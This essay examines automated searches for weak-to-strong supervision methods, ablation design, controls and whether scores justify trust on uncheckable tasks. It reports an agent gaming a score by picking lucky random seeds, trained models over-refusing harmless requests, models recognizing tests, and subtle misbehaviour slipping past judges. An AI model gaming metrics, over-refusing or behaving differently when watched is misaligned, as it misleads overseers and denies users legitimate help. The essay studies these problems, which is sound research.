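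Epiplexity (0.62) takes its name from *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), which coined the term for the structure in data that an observer with limited computing power can learn, as opposed to the data's random content. A rough measure of it is the area between a model's training loss curve and its final loss. The agents reduced this to one number per example, the student's loss on its first pass over the example minus its loss on the last.

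Their method first replaces the teacher's labels with better ones. It splits the data in two, trains the student on each half and has it label the other. Then it measures the drop in loss on each example and moves the labels of the 40% of examples with the smallest drops towards 50:50, on the theory that those labels are noise. Finally, it trains the student on all the examples.

The drop in loss on a single example is a doubtful guide to whether its label is noise. If the student already gives a correct label a probability of 0.95 and ends at 0.98, its loss, the negative logarithm of that probability, falls by only 0.03. If it gives a wrong label a probability of 0.05 and then memorizes it, ending at 0.90, the loss falls by 2.9. The measure would classify the correct label as noise and the memorized mistake as structure. Finzi and colleagues caution that epiplexity doesn't indicate whether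 the structure is relevant to a particular task. The method may work because most of the remaining labels are right by then, or because the relabelling produces most of the gain, which someone could check by leaving out the epiplexity step.

### How much comes from the teacher

The five methods divide the work between teacher and student quite differently.

| Method | PGR | What the weak labels supply | What the student supplies |
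|---|---|---|---|
| CCS with evolution strategy | 0.93 | The probe's direction, part of the weighting and the labels for one training pass | The probe, and a refinement step without labels |
| EM Posterior | 0.78 | Evidence for or against each answer | A prior for each answer, which dominates if the teacher seems unreliable |
| Overlap Density | 0.75 | All the training labels | Representations that decide which half to keep |
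| MDL Curriculum | 0.68 | All the training labels and their order | Nothing beyond ordinary training |
| Epiplexity | 0.62 | The starting labels | New labels, and the drop in loss |

The two highest-scoring methods draw heavily on what the student already contains, which fits the elicitation account. But these are five selected methods on one dataset, and MDL Curriculum, which relies most on the teacher, beat Epiplexity. The student's knowledge also wasn't enough by itself, at least with the techniques the two researchers tuned, since their unsupervised elicitation baseline, which takes its labels from the strong model, scored no more than 0.23.

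The weak labels may mostly show the model which task to do. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a dataset in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The paper's method, which uses no outside labels, failed on this dataset because nothing in the model links good poetry with the sun. A teacher that was right only 60% of the time could have helped, since its labels would have favoured the sun poems. If weak labels mainly identify the task, removing most of them should barely change the 0.93 method's score.

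When the task is already prominent in the student, the methods gain mainly by combining two sources that make different mistakes. This condition already appears in theories of weak supervision, and none of the five methods adds a new one. The search indicates how much meeting the condition can help with this pair of models on this dataset.

The failures are more useful for predicting when the methods will work. An overseer could measure the student's margins on a new task before training, without gold labels. If the margins were as weak as those on Sonnet 4, EM Posterior would help little. On code, the margins might have looked fine, and an overseer would have needed some correct answers to discover that the student's predictions were poor.

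## Ablations and other tests of why a method works

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method to measure what that part contributes. For example, one could rerun the Epiplexity method without its epiplexity step. Ablations are the usual way to find out where a gain comes from, but they are easy to misread when the parts affect each other.

Suppose a baseline has a PGR of 0.20 and a new method adds two parts, A and B. These scores are invented:

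| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| With A | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Suppose a method adds two parts, A and B, to a baseline. Removing A from the full method lowers the score from 0.55 to 0.50, so A seems to add 0.05. Adding A to the baseline raises the score from 0.20 to 0.50, so A seems to add 0.30. The same is true of B. Both measurements are correct but differ because the parts have largely the same effect. For instance, A might discard wrong labels before training, and B might stop the training before the student learns them. Someone who only removed each part separately would credit A and B with a combined 0.10 of the total gain of 0.35.

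Removing parts one at a time overstates their contributions when the parts depend on each other. A probe and a few weak labels may each be useless without the other, since the labels set the probe's direction. Suppose the score is 0.20 with neither part or only one, and 0.55 with both. Removing either part lowers the score by 0.35, and the two drops add up to 0.70, twice the real gain.

### Testing every combination

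A factorial design avoids both errors by testing every combination of parts. In the table, A adds 0.30 without B and 0.05 with it, an average of 0.175. The difference between those two effects, −0.25, is the interaction. A negative interaction means that the parts' effects overlap, and a positive one means that each part increases the other's effect.

The number of versions to test doubles with each part of the method. Two parts need four versions, five need 32 and ten need 1,024. Each version also needs repeated runs, because differences between scores are noisier than the scores. If every score has an independent standard error of 0.05, the 0.05 drop from removing A has a standard error of 0.07, so it could easily be chance. The interaction has a standard error of 0.10.

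Researchers can do fewer runs by testing a well-chosen fraction of the combinations, if they assume that interactions among three or more parts are small. Some parts can also be switched off without new training. The April method that scored 0.93 has at least five parts to test: the weighting based on the probe, the training pass, the refinement step, the averaging over both orders of the replies, and the combination of 16 runs. The last two only change how the predictions are combined, so eight kinds of training run would cover all 32 versions. With 16 seeds each, that is 128 runs. At two hours per run, they would take 256 hours of computing, which is modest next to a search of 800 agent-hours.

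Each version of the method also needs its own tuning. If the agents chose a learning rate to suit the full method, a version with one part removed may do badly only because that rate doesn't suit it.

### What removing a part leaves open

Even a full factorial design shows only which parts matter. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, call ablation "neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method" and point out that checking its robustness and examining its errors can also help.

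The April method Overlap Density trains on the most promising half of the data. Suppose that training on all the data instead lowered its PGR from 0.75 to 0.25. This would show that the selection step matters, but not why. The selected labels may be right more often, training on fewer examples may give the student less time to learn the teacher's mistakes, or the step may help by balancing the two answers. These explanations predict failures on different datasets.

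A published ablation has a similar problem. In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), strong student models learned math from a weaker teacher model's solutions, with or without the written reasoning. With the reasoning, the student beat its teacher, scoring 75.2% against 74.8% on GSM8K and 27.2% against 23.8% on MATH, a harder set. With final answers only, the student did worse than its teacher, scoring 13.6% against 14.6% on GSM8K and 11.4% against 14.6% on MATH. The paper's explanation is that the reasoning lets the student check each step.

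That may be right, but removing the reasoning also cut the teacher's accuracy on GSM8K from 74.8% to 14.6%, and a teacher that is wrong that often might fail to help any student, with or without written reasoning. One could separate the two explanations by using a teacher that writes out its reasoning but is right only about 15% of the time. If its student improves on it, the reasoning itself probably matters.

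### The student without its teacher

The most important control for any weak-to-strong method is the untrained student with a good prompt. PGR counts all accuracy above the teacher's as recovered, including what the student could already do. If the teacher gets 60% right, the ceiling is 80% and the untrained student gets 72%, prompting alone has a PGR of 0.60. A method with a PGR of 0.75 then gets 75% right, only three percentage points more than the untrained student.

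Wen and colleagues ran this control in April, with a highly optimized prompt that Anthropic had used for its own pretrained models. They plot the prompt's score on all three datasets but don't give the number in the text, where they report only that most baselines had a PGR of around 0.2. The human baseline of 0.23 covers only the four tuned methods, so the prompt could have scored higher. But if it had, they would presumably have compared the agents with the prompt instead, so simply asking the student probably explains little of the 0.97.

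A single prompt is still a fairly weak control for these methods. EM Posterior starts by prompting the untrained student with each question in six ways, and averaging those answers may already remove much of the student's bias towards one position. A fairer control would score that average by itself. If it reached 0.60, the teacher's labels and the training would account for only 0.18 of EM Posterior's 0.78.

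The student can also improve without a teacher. *Zero-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) describes a method that draws out a model's abilities over several rounds without gold labels. In one comparison, a plain prompt scored 40.7, and the method scored between 57.5 and 63.2, depending on how many examples were in the prompt. If a weak-to-strong method beats a plain prompt by 20 points, its teacher might therefore have contributed nothing to the gain.

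### Changing what the teacher supplies

If a method clearly beats the unaided student, the next question is what the weak labels contribute. Each label may be evidence about its own item, or the labels together may mainly show the student which task to do. The method may also make no use of the labels and rely on the student's knowledge or a pattern in the dataset. Changing the labels can distinguish these explanations. The table shows what each explanation predicts for a method that uses weak labels to choose the direction of a probe, like the one that scored 0.93.

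| Test | Each label informs its own item | The labels identify the task | The labels don't matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels among the items | Accuracy near chance in every run | Some runs far above chance, others far below | No change |
| Keep 1% of the labels | A large drop | Little change | No change |
| Use no labels | The method fails or falls back on the student's own answers | The student may do the wrong task | No change |
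| Use a more accurate teacher | The student improves with the teacher | Little change once the teacher is clearly better than chance | No change |

Shuffling keeps the proportion of "yes" and "no" labels but breaks the link between labels and items. The split in the second column occurs because the shuffled labels set the probe's direction at random. If the probe separates good replies from bad ones with 80% accuracy, about half the runs should end near 80% and the others, with the direction reversed, near 20%. The average would be 50%, which on its own would wrongly suggest that the student had learned nothing. Each run therefore needs a fresh shuffle and its own score.

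Training with no labels is a different test from shuffling them, because a student trained on shuffled labels may learn noise and lose accuracy it already had. For EM Posterior, one can remove the teacher by training the student on its own prior. If the student still scores close to 0.78, the teacher's labels were unnecessary. A score well below 0.78 would show that the labels helped, but not whether they identified the task or corrected individual answers. Keeping a small share of the labels helps to separate the two.

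Varying the teacher's accuracy can change PGR even when the student's accuracy stays the same, because the teacher's accuracy is part of the formula for PGR. Suppose the student gets 75% right with either of two teachers, and the ceiling is 80%. Its PGR is 0.75 with a 60% accurate teacher and 0.50 with a 70% accurate one. This test should therefore compare the student's accuracy instead of PGR.

How the experimenter makes the teacher worse also matters, because random errors do less harm than errors the student can copy. The test should therefore include both kinds of error at the same teacher accuracy. For example, the experimenter could flip labels at random in one version and use a smaller teacher in the other.

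A good test for methods that use the teacher's confidence is to shuffle the confidence values among the examples and leave the labels unchanged. In MDL Curriculum, the first training phase would then use a random half of the data instead of the most confidently labelled half. If the PGR stays near 0.68, the gain comes from the two-phase schedule, and the compressibility of the labels doesn't explain it. If the PGR falls to about 0.23, the confidence values matter.

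Confident labels could matter because they are probably right more often, but also because the examples may be easier to learn from. To separate these explanations, an experimenter with gold labels can choose the first half at random while matching the confident half's share of correct labels. If this works just as well, label accuracy explains the gain, and any other way of finding accurate labels should help too.

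### Predicting a failure

A failure supports an explanation more strongly if the explanation predicted it than if the explanation came afterwards. Wen and colleagues saw one method fail on code and only then attributed the failure to the untrained student's weak predictions. Their explanation is plausible, but math and code differ in many other ways that might also explain the failure.

Someone could test this explanation on the math dataset, where the method worked, by making the student's untrained predictions as poor as they were on code, for example with a bad prompt. If the explanation is right, the method should then do harm on math too. If the method still works, the explanation is wrong, or at least incomplete. The reverse experiment would improve the untrained predictions on code, perhaps by letting the student reason before it answers, and the method should then succeed there.

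A prediction also has to be specific enough to fail. "EM Posterior will do worse on harder datasets" would fit almost any result. A better prediction is that its PGR will be below 0 on datasets where the untrained student is usually wrong when it confidently disagrees with the teacher. A researcher can identify these datasets using gold labels on a few hundred items, write down where the method should fail, and then run it. The test is strongest where another explanation predicts success. For example, if the gain came from averaging away random errors in the weak labels, EM Posterior should help on some of these datasets.

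### Gains that disappeared

Machine-learning researchers have often explained gains that later disappeared in a fairer comparison. Lipton and Steinhardt describe a series of improvements in language modelling that researchers credited to their new network designs. When another team tuned all the designs equally well, the LSTM, a standard network that had hardly changed since 1997, performed best. The gains had come from better tuning of settings such as the learning rate, and researchers might have learned more from papers about that tuning.

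The largest such test in this report is in metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, retested 13 training losses published between 2006 and 2019. They gave each loss the same network, image processing and optimizer, tuned it in 50 automatic rounds on data separate from the test set, and averaged ten training runs. Many papers had claimed to more than double the performance of the 2006 contrastive loss, but in the retest the newer losses were at most slightly better. On photos of birds, the contrastive loss did best of all, and its top match was correct 68.1% of the time with four trained copies combined. On cars and shopping products, the best newer losses led it by three to four points.

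The apparent progress had several ordinary causes. Some papers used a stronger pretrained network than the methods they compared against. Most tuned on the test set. Many copied low scores for the old losses from earlier papers, and some of those scores seem to come from a 2016 implementation that used only a small fraction of the available image pairs. The code released with one 2019 paper froze some of the network's parameters, which added two points on the bird photos, according to a comment in the code. The paper didn't mention the freezing.

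Musgrave and colleagues add that if a gain doesn't exist, the explanation for it must be invalid too. That is slightly too strong, since a mechanism can be real and still have no measurable effect, but the missing gain leaves the explanation without evidence.

The April search needs a similar check, because MDL Curriculum's score suggests that better tuning might have raised the human baselines considerably. Giving each of the four baselines 50 rounds of automatic tuning would take 200 two-hour runs, or about 400 hours of computing. The tuning probably wouldn't close the 0.74 gap, but it would show how much of the gap comes from new ideas.

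In weak-to-strong research, EleutherAI has come closest to such a check. It tried several changes besides those described earlier, including training only on examples the student was unsure about, and twice using a student's labels to train a fresh copy of that student. None of them reliably beat plain training across 21 datasets. EleutherAI also replaced the student's rounded guess in the confidence loss with the student's actual probability. In principle this tests whether the rounding matters, but the original loss had shown no clear benefit at that model size, so there was hardly any gain to explain.

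In the 2026 follow-up study by Chen and colleagues, agents trained other models to resist jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. There were three teams of eight agents, and each team optimized for a single benchmark. On these benchmarks, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winning method on the three related benchmarks that the team had not optimized for, the average change in score was within 0.03 of zero.

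The researchers found part of the reason with a second control, which checked whether the models still answered harmless requests. They rejected methods that made the models refuse too many. On the benchmark with the 79% result, the rejected methods closed 95% of the gap and the accepted ones 43%. The worst rejected method left a model that answered only 6% of harmless requests. A model that refuses nearly everything looks very safe on a benchmark that contains only harmful requests, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model recognizes attacks or just refuses most requests.

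### What the agents tested

According to Wen and colleagues, the April agents usually ran extensive ablations and removed most parts that didn't help. The write-up doesn't include the results, so readers can't tell which parts of the five published methods matter. The agents were also trying to raise a score, and removing one part at a time works well enough for that. In the invented example at the start, an agent that found that removing A lowered the score by only 0.05 could drop it and keep a simpler method that scores 0.50. The agent would then record A as nearly useless, although A alone would have worked just as well as B.

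The researchers tracked complexity because they worried that agents would pile up tricks that work on only one dataset. Complexity levelled off while PGR kept climbing, which is mildly reassuring, but an agent can fit a test set without adding code. The agent that kept picking the luckiest random seed did this, and so would one that only adjusted the weights in a formula.

In the August follow-up, complexity didn't level off. Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of every method from 1 to 100, based on its description, and the ratings rose over the run for all ten faults that the agents were trying to remove. More complex methods also tended to score higher. But later methods were both more complex and better, so complexity and score would be correlated even if complexity contributed nothing. When Chen and colleagues compared methods from the same stage of a run, the correlation weakened or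 reversed.

That makes it unlikely that complexity by itself drives the score, but comparing only methods from the same stage is an imperfect adjustment. If later methods did better because of their added parts, this comparison would hide much of that effect. Removing parts from the winning methods would test this more directly.

Chen and colleagues ran a larger kind of ablation for one fault, sycophancy, by repeating the whole search with limits on what the agents could change. They wanted to see whether the gains came from the training objective or the training data. In the strictest version, agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, on public data copied word for word. Looser versions let them build their own data, and then also use self-distillation, which trains the model to match the predictions of a teacher made from the model itself.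 The table shows how much of the gap to a perfect score the best method closed.

| Allowed training objective | Public data only | Free choice of data |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Supervised fine-tuning plus self-distillation | Not run | 18.7% |
| Anything | Not run | 26.4% |

They conclude that the objective matters more than the data. Free choice of data didn't help with supervised fine-tuning, while self-distillation accounted for about two thirds of the improvement from 4.5% to 26.4%. They credit most of the rest to activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal activations. The agents used steering to build a less sycophantic version of the model, then used that version as the teacher for self-distillation.

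The empty cells limit this conclusion. Chen and colleagues suggest that self-made data helps only when the objective can make use of it. Testing this interaction requires a run with self-distillation and public data. If that run also reached about 18%, freedom over the data would add little under either objective. If it reached only 6%, the gain would depend on both the objective and the data, and neither could be said to matter more.

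The score is also a geometric mean, which exaggerates the differences because one benchmark with almost no improvement pulls the total down sharply. With supervised fine-tuning and free data, the best method closed 37% of the gap on a benchmark about giving feedback but only 1.1% on one about judging people's personal conflicts. Without limits, these figures were 68% and 33%. Supervised fine-tuning therefore reduced one kind of sycophancy a good deal, despite its total of 4.5%. The researchers also ran each version only once and didn't test the winners on benchmarks outside the search.

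The same study removed parts of the system the agents worked in, again on sycophancy. After 150 scored methods, the full system had closed 23.3% of the gap. The system closed 17.1% without the forum where agents share results, 20.7% with neither internet access nor the literature review, and 29.4% with the review but no internet access.

Chen and colleagues call these results suggestive, because each comes from a single run and repeated runs of the same system differed by more than these gaps. Removing the forum lowered the score by 6.2 points, while removing internet access but keeping the review raised it by 6.1. If the first difference is evidence that sharing results helps, then the second is evidence that internet access hurts. If repeated runs had a standard deviation of 8 points, each version would need about 14 runs for a 6-point gap to reach two standard errors. Each run occupies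 five agents for up to 48 hours.

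## Whether trust beyond human ability needs an explanation

Researchers can test a method on math problems or chat replies because somebody knows the answers. The purpose of weak-to-strong supervision, though, is to train models for work that nobody can check. The case against trusting a method there on the strength of its score goes roughly like this:

1. A method can get a score only on tasks where someone has the answers.
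2. People want to use the method on tasks where no one does.
3. Whether it still works there depends on conditions that may have changed.
4. Only someone who knows why the method works can tell which conditions matter.
5. Scores alone therefore can't justify trusting the method on tasks that no one can check.

The first three premises are fairly convincing. The fourth is too strong, because a long record of scores in varied settings also gives some evidence about which conditions matter.

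### Scores that need no answer key

Some scores don't use correct answers. Anthropic, for example, uses automated auditing to measure how well its production models behave. Jan Leike, a co-author of both the 2023 study and the April one, describes the method in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). An AI agent puts the model into a scenario, such as working as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to make it misbehave. Another model then judges the transcript. Leike considers this method very imperfect but the best measure of alignment so far.

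There is no answer key here, but people can still read the transcripts and see whether the judge was right. If they couldn't, the score could improve even though the model misbehaved just as often. Suppose the judge catches 90% of crude misbehaviour but only 10% of subtle misbehaviour. A model that misbehaves crudely in 10% of scenarios gets a measured rate of 9%. If it learns to misbehave subtly in 10% of scenarios instead, the measured rate falls to 1%.

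Leike also gives an example of researchers checking the cause of such a score. Models might have behaved well only because they recognized the tests. For Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic removed a dataset that had made the model much more likely to recognize that it was being tested. The final model recognized tests much less often and behaved better, so test recognition probably doesn't account for most of the improvement.

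Evidence of whether work is good can also arrive late. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), Griffin, who works at the UK's AI Security Institute, points out that a document on company culture is hard to grade but may eventually affect profits. Similarly, a good idea for making AI more capable eventually raises benchmark results. But the most direct feedback is often the least safe. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but some of them may die. An experiment in a petri dish is safe, but its result may not hold in people. For alignment, the direct test would be to deploy a superhuman system and see whether it causes a catastrophe. Late feedback is fine when mistakes do little harm, but mistakes in the weak supervision of superhuman systems could do great harm.

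### Whether people have to supervise superhuman work

Leike thinks people don't need to align a superintelligence themselves if they can build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. Researchers could judge the model's work because alignment is their own field, and the model could then work out how to align stronger systems.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Carlsmith makes a similar case. He borrows Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that safely does alignment research at the level of the best human experts. He argues that if people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP, since that is no harder, and would probably align the superintelligence sooner with its help.

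Eventually, though, the automated researchers would have to align systems whose work neither they nor people could check. Under the plan, the extrapolation would still be necessary, but it would happen later and an AI would do it.

Weak supervision may also be needed earlier than that. Wen and colleagues hope that a general solution to it would let agents move on to research problems without measurable outcomes. The agents would then rely on that solution for problems where no score could reveal that it had failed.

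People can be poor judges even of research at their own level. Carlsmith notes that experts disagree about which existing alignment research is good, so it isn't obvious whose standard an AI should meet. People also usually have some evidence that a human colleague is trying to do good work, but they may not have such evidence about an AI.

Leike accepts that reading a model's work only helps up to a point. He writes that once people no longer understand what models are doing on many tasks, improving the models would feel like raising the score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He calls this the hard problem of alignment and says it remains unsolved.

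### What may change between the test and the use

Burns and colleagues named two differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models, and both could make today's scores too high.

First, future models may copy their supervisors' errors more easily. Pretraining on a vast amount of human writing encourages a model to learn how people go wrong, whereas pretraining did not particularly encourage the students in the 2023 experiments to learn how a small model goes wrong. If most people believe the same wrong answer to a medical question, the model can probably predict that answer, and training on people's labels would reinforce it. The model could then report what a person would say instead of its own better answer.

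In an encouraging result from 2023, larger student models copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes, but the teachers were small models. With human teachers the trend could reverse, since larger models are usually better at predicting what people will write.

Burns and colleagues suggest checking this by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise the strongest current models. Another test could have a group of non-experts and a small model, equally accurate on the same questions, each teach a student, and measure how often the student repeats each teacher's mistakes. If it repeats the people's mistakes more often, PGRs measured with model teachers overestimate the PGRs human teachers would get.

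The other difference is pretraining leakage. Today's students were pretrained on a great deal of human work on the tested tasks. For example, the pretraining data of the GPT-4 models very likely contained science questions much like those in SciQ. For a task beyond human ability, no correct human answers exist. A model might learn such a task through reinforcement learning, and its knowledge could be harder to bring out. The 2023 image experiment, whose students were pretrained without class labels, suggests that leakage doesn't fully explain the results.

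Burns and colleagues conjecture that leakage helps prompting more than fine-tuning. If so, it is especially likely to help the April method EM Posterior, which starts from the untrained student's answers to prompts. Wen and colleagues made sure that models couldn't solve their datasets by recalling memorized pretraining data, but leakage is broader than memorization. For example, a student may have read thousands of discussions about what makes a reply helpful without seeing any test item.

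Conditions can also change if developers use a student as a reward model, training another model to produce whatever the student rates highly. Suppose one reply in 1,000 is bad but gets the student's top rating. This error hardly affects accuracy on a random sample of replies. But if a developer generates 1,000 replies and keeps the top-rated one, there is a 63% chance that the 1,000 include at least one of these bad replies. Burns and colleagues list this kind of optimization pressure as something still to test.

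These changes need not be harmful. Stronger models may represent the truth more clearly, which would make them easier to supervise. But the argument depends only on the possibility of harm, and the April methods' failures on code and on Sonnet 4 show that much smaller changes can matter.

### Trends across model sizes

Regularities can support predictions without any explanation. Babylonian astronomers used a cycle of about 18 years to predict when eclipses were possible, without a correct theory of how the Moon moves. If PGR changed just as regularly with model size, researchers could measure it on models they can check and extrapolate to larger ones.

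Extrapolating PGR to larger models can be fairly precise. Suppose someone measures PGR at five model sizes, each ten times the last, with a standard error of 0.05, and the results lie close to a straight line. The predicted PGR for a model 1,000 times larger than the largest one tested then has a standard error of only about 0.08. Researchers can also test the extrapolation by fitting the line to the smaller models and predicting the results for the larger ones. A method that passed this test on many tasks and with many model families would deserve considerable confidence at the next size up.

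However, the calculation assumes that the line stays straight. In 2023, PGR rose with the student's size on language tasks but fell in chess, so a prediction based only on the language results would have been wrong for chess. The best method may also change with size. Wen and colleagues report that approaches using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed on their small models, and expect that some might work on larger ones.

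More data could settle many such questions, but it can't show what happens when the teacher changes from a model to a person, or when the task goes beyond what people have written about. Every point on the line comes from a task with known answers. The final step differs from all the earlier ones, and the fit of the line can't show whether that difference matters.

### Drugs whose mechanism nobody knew

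Medicine has a better record of trusting results without explanations. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for more than half a century and are still not certain why it works.

Plausible mechanisms have misled doctors badly. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible made the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it did not. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. The treated group had more lung cancer cases and more deaths than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical development never win approval, although developers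 usually have a theory of why they should work.

When theories fail this often, a careful trial is better evidence than a plausible explanation. Requiring an explanation first would have denied patients aspirin and lithium. Proposed explanations often fail in machine learning too. For example, reported gains in metric learning vanished when the methods were compared fairly.

A drug trial tests the drug on the kind of patients who will take it and measures whether they get better. Later patients may be older or have other illnesses, so doctors extrapolate, but they can usually see when a treatment isn't working. A weak-to-strong experiment is more like an animal study with no human trial to follow. In medicine, animal results don't replace human trials because they predict effects in people too poorly.

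Regulators also approve a drug for particular conditions. A similar rule for weak supervision would allow a method on the kinds of task where researchers had checked it against correct answers, and forbid it on the tasks it was designed for. The medical analogy is a strong argument for trusting scores, but only where people can measure the outcome.

### Carrying a result to a new population

The philosopher Daniel Steel studied how scientists extrapolate in his book *Across the Boundaries* (2008). *Comparative process tracing*, Russo's (2009) review of the book, describes two problems that Steel thinks any account of extrapolation must solve. One is that the population scientists have studied may differ in important ways from the one they care about. The other, the extrapolator's circle, is that checking whether the first population is a good model of the second seems to require already knowing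 what they want to learn about the second. Trott, in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, describes many of the difficulties in research on language models as questions about the limits of extrapolation.

Weak supervision has a similar circularity. A method that relies on the student's confident answers will work on a new task if those answers are mostly right, but checking this requires known correct answers for the task, which nobody has.

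Steel's solution is to learn the mechanism in the population that scientists can study, then compare it with the other population only at the stages where the two are most likely to differ. His main example is aflatoxin, a poison that causes liver cancer in rats. Rats are a better model than mice because the way they process aflatoxin is closer to the way people do, but scientists still have to account for differences between rats and people. They can study how human bodies process aflatoxin without waiting to see who gets cancer.

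Steel also states a theorem. Suppose a substance causes cancer in rats, and none of the pathways by which it acts in rats counteracts the others. Then it also raises the risk of cancer in people, as long as the mechanism is intact in at least some people.

The theorem gives the direction of an effect but not its size, and an overseer needs both. Its condition about pathways also rules out some of the April methods. For example, EM Posterior's influences conflict because it corrects labels where the student is right and spoils them where the student is wrong. An intact mechanism could therefore still do harm.

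Tracing the steps is still useful. EM Posterior gets the student's opinion, uses it to change labels and trains on the result. The last two steps are likely to work in much the same way on any yes-or-no task, so the first step is the one to examine. This reduces the question of whether the method will work to the narrower question of whether the student is usually right where it confidently disagrees with the teacher. An overseer still needs some correct answers to settle that.

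Russo objects that people apply drug trial results to larger populations without comparing mechanisms. That is true, and the practice works best where the new patients resemble those in the trial. She also points out that several mechanisms can produce the same data, so inferring that a cause operates in a new population doesn't tell scientists how it operates there.

Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013) are more sceptical in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*. They argue that people often understand mechanisms incompletely, that what holds in a tightly controlled laboratory may not hold elsewhere, that mechanisms can behave paradoxically, and that the extrapolator's circle remains a difficulty. They still conclude that, once scientists have dealt with these problems, they should use knowledge of mechanisms to reduce the uncertainty of extrapolation, though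 nothing can remove it entirely.

The fourth premise should therefore be weaker. Scores can show that a method still works under the changes researchers have tried. A tested explanation of why it works helps them judge changes they haven't tried, although the explanation may be wrong or incomplete. This weaker premise is enough for the conclusion, because researchers can't score how a method does on tasks that no one can check.

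### Searching first and explaining later

Requiring an explanation before anyone searches would be a mistake. Lion, an algorithm for training neural networks, came from an automated search that Google researchers published in 2023. The search mutated short programs and kept those that trained small models well, and the researchers then tested the best ones on larger models and simplified the winner. For each parameter θ, with gradient g and a running average m of past gradients, Lion computes

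c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

θ ← θ − η(sign(c) + λθ)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g

The learning rate η sets the size of each step, λ is the weight decay, which pulls parameters towards 0, and the two β values control how quickly old gradients lose influence. Because Lion uses only the sign of c, that part of each step has the same size for every parameter. Lion matched or beat AdamW, the standard choice, on many image and language tasks, although nobody had derived it from a theory.

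Theorists soon found out more about what it does. With weight decay, Lion in effect minimizes the loss while keeping every parameter between −1/λ and 1/λ. Part of this is easy to see. The sign is never larger than 1 in size, so for a small learning rate each step satisfies

|new θ| − 1/λ ≤ (1 − ηλ)(|old θ| − 1/λ)

A parameter that starts beyond the limit therefore moves back towards it, and one inside the limit stays inside. With a λ of 0.1, the limit is 10. This explains what the weight decay setting does and gives users a prediction they can test.

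The search that found Lion gave theorists something worth explaining, and the same could happen with the April methods. Explaining Lion only after the search mattered little because people who use it can watch the training loss and switch to another algorithm if it does badly. They never had to trust it where they couldn't measure the result. An explanation of a weak-to-strong method can also come after the search, but it has to come before anyone relies on the method for work they can't check.

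### Whether a number should guide alignment research

Some researchers want to measure more alignment work with a score. Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, contrasts alignment with fields such as the design of network architectures, where everyone agrees on what counts as progress. Without an agreed measure, he argues, newcomers don't know what to work on, nobody can tell which approaches are working, and a few influential people steer the field.

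His proposal concerns alignment auditing, the investigation of a model for hidden or worrying behaviour. Researchers plant a flaw in a model, give an AI agent some tools and count how often the agent finds it. A tool is useful if it raises the agent's success rate. In early tests, interpretability tools and a search over the model's training data appeared to help most.

Richard Ngo replied that a numbers-go-up science is an oxymoron. He argued that great advances bring new concepts, which people can't compare with the old ones on a number chosen beforehand. He also thinks a bad metric is worse than none. Marks agreed about bad metrics but answered that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to show that an insight is real. Both points apply to PGR. A rise to 0.97 on a hard dataset suggests that somebody has found something, but it doesn't show what they found.

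Ryan Greenblatt was broadly sympathetic, but his largest concern was that the test models would differ too much from the cases of misalignment that worry him most. Current models are bad at hiding their aims, so simply probing their behaviour works well, but he doesn't expect it to work on those more capable systems. Tests with planted flaws face the same extrapolation problem as tests with hidden gold labels.

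Marks shares some of this worry. He writes that it would be scary if all the evidence of progress came from planted flaws, and he suggests also testing whether agents can find flaws that appeared in released models, such as the sycophancy that led OpenAI to withdraw a version of GPT-4o. At the time, he had only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits, which he estimates took 8 to 12 person-months to build. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) has since released 56 models with planted behaviours. That makes it harder to tune a tool to one model, but all the flaws are still planted.

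Carlsmith divides research into three kinds, which helps show where a score is no longer enough. In "number go up" work, people can judge a result by a single measurement. In normal science, they judge it by experiments, predictions and sometimes mathematics. In conceptual research, they can only think and argue about it, and he considers their record at this fairly weak.

Raising PGR is number-go-up work, and explaining why a method works is normal science. Deciding whether the method will work where nobody can check is at least partly conceptual, because no experiment can settle the question beforehand. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful about automating the experimental work, and thinks it could greatly improve how people evaluate the conceptual work. If he is right, agents that investigate why weak supervision works could be more useful than agents that raise PGR a little further.

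### Errors that reviewers miss

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that this kind of automation could make people confident in a dangerous system even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Nobody can directly measure whether a very capable system is aligned, so researchers rely on proxies such as honesty tests. They then have to judge what the proxies imply, and human judgement may be systematically wrong about this.

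Some researchers expect AI-generated errors to be harder to catch than human ones, because training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

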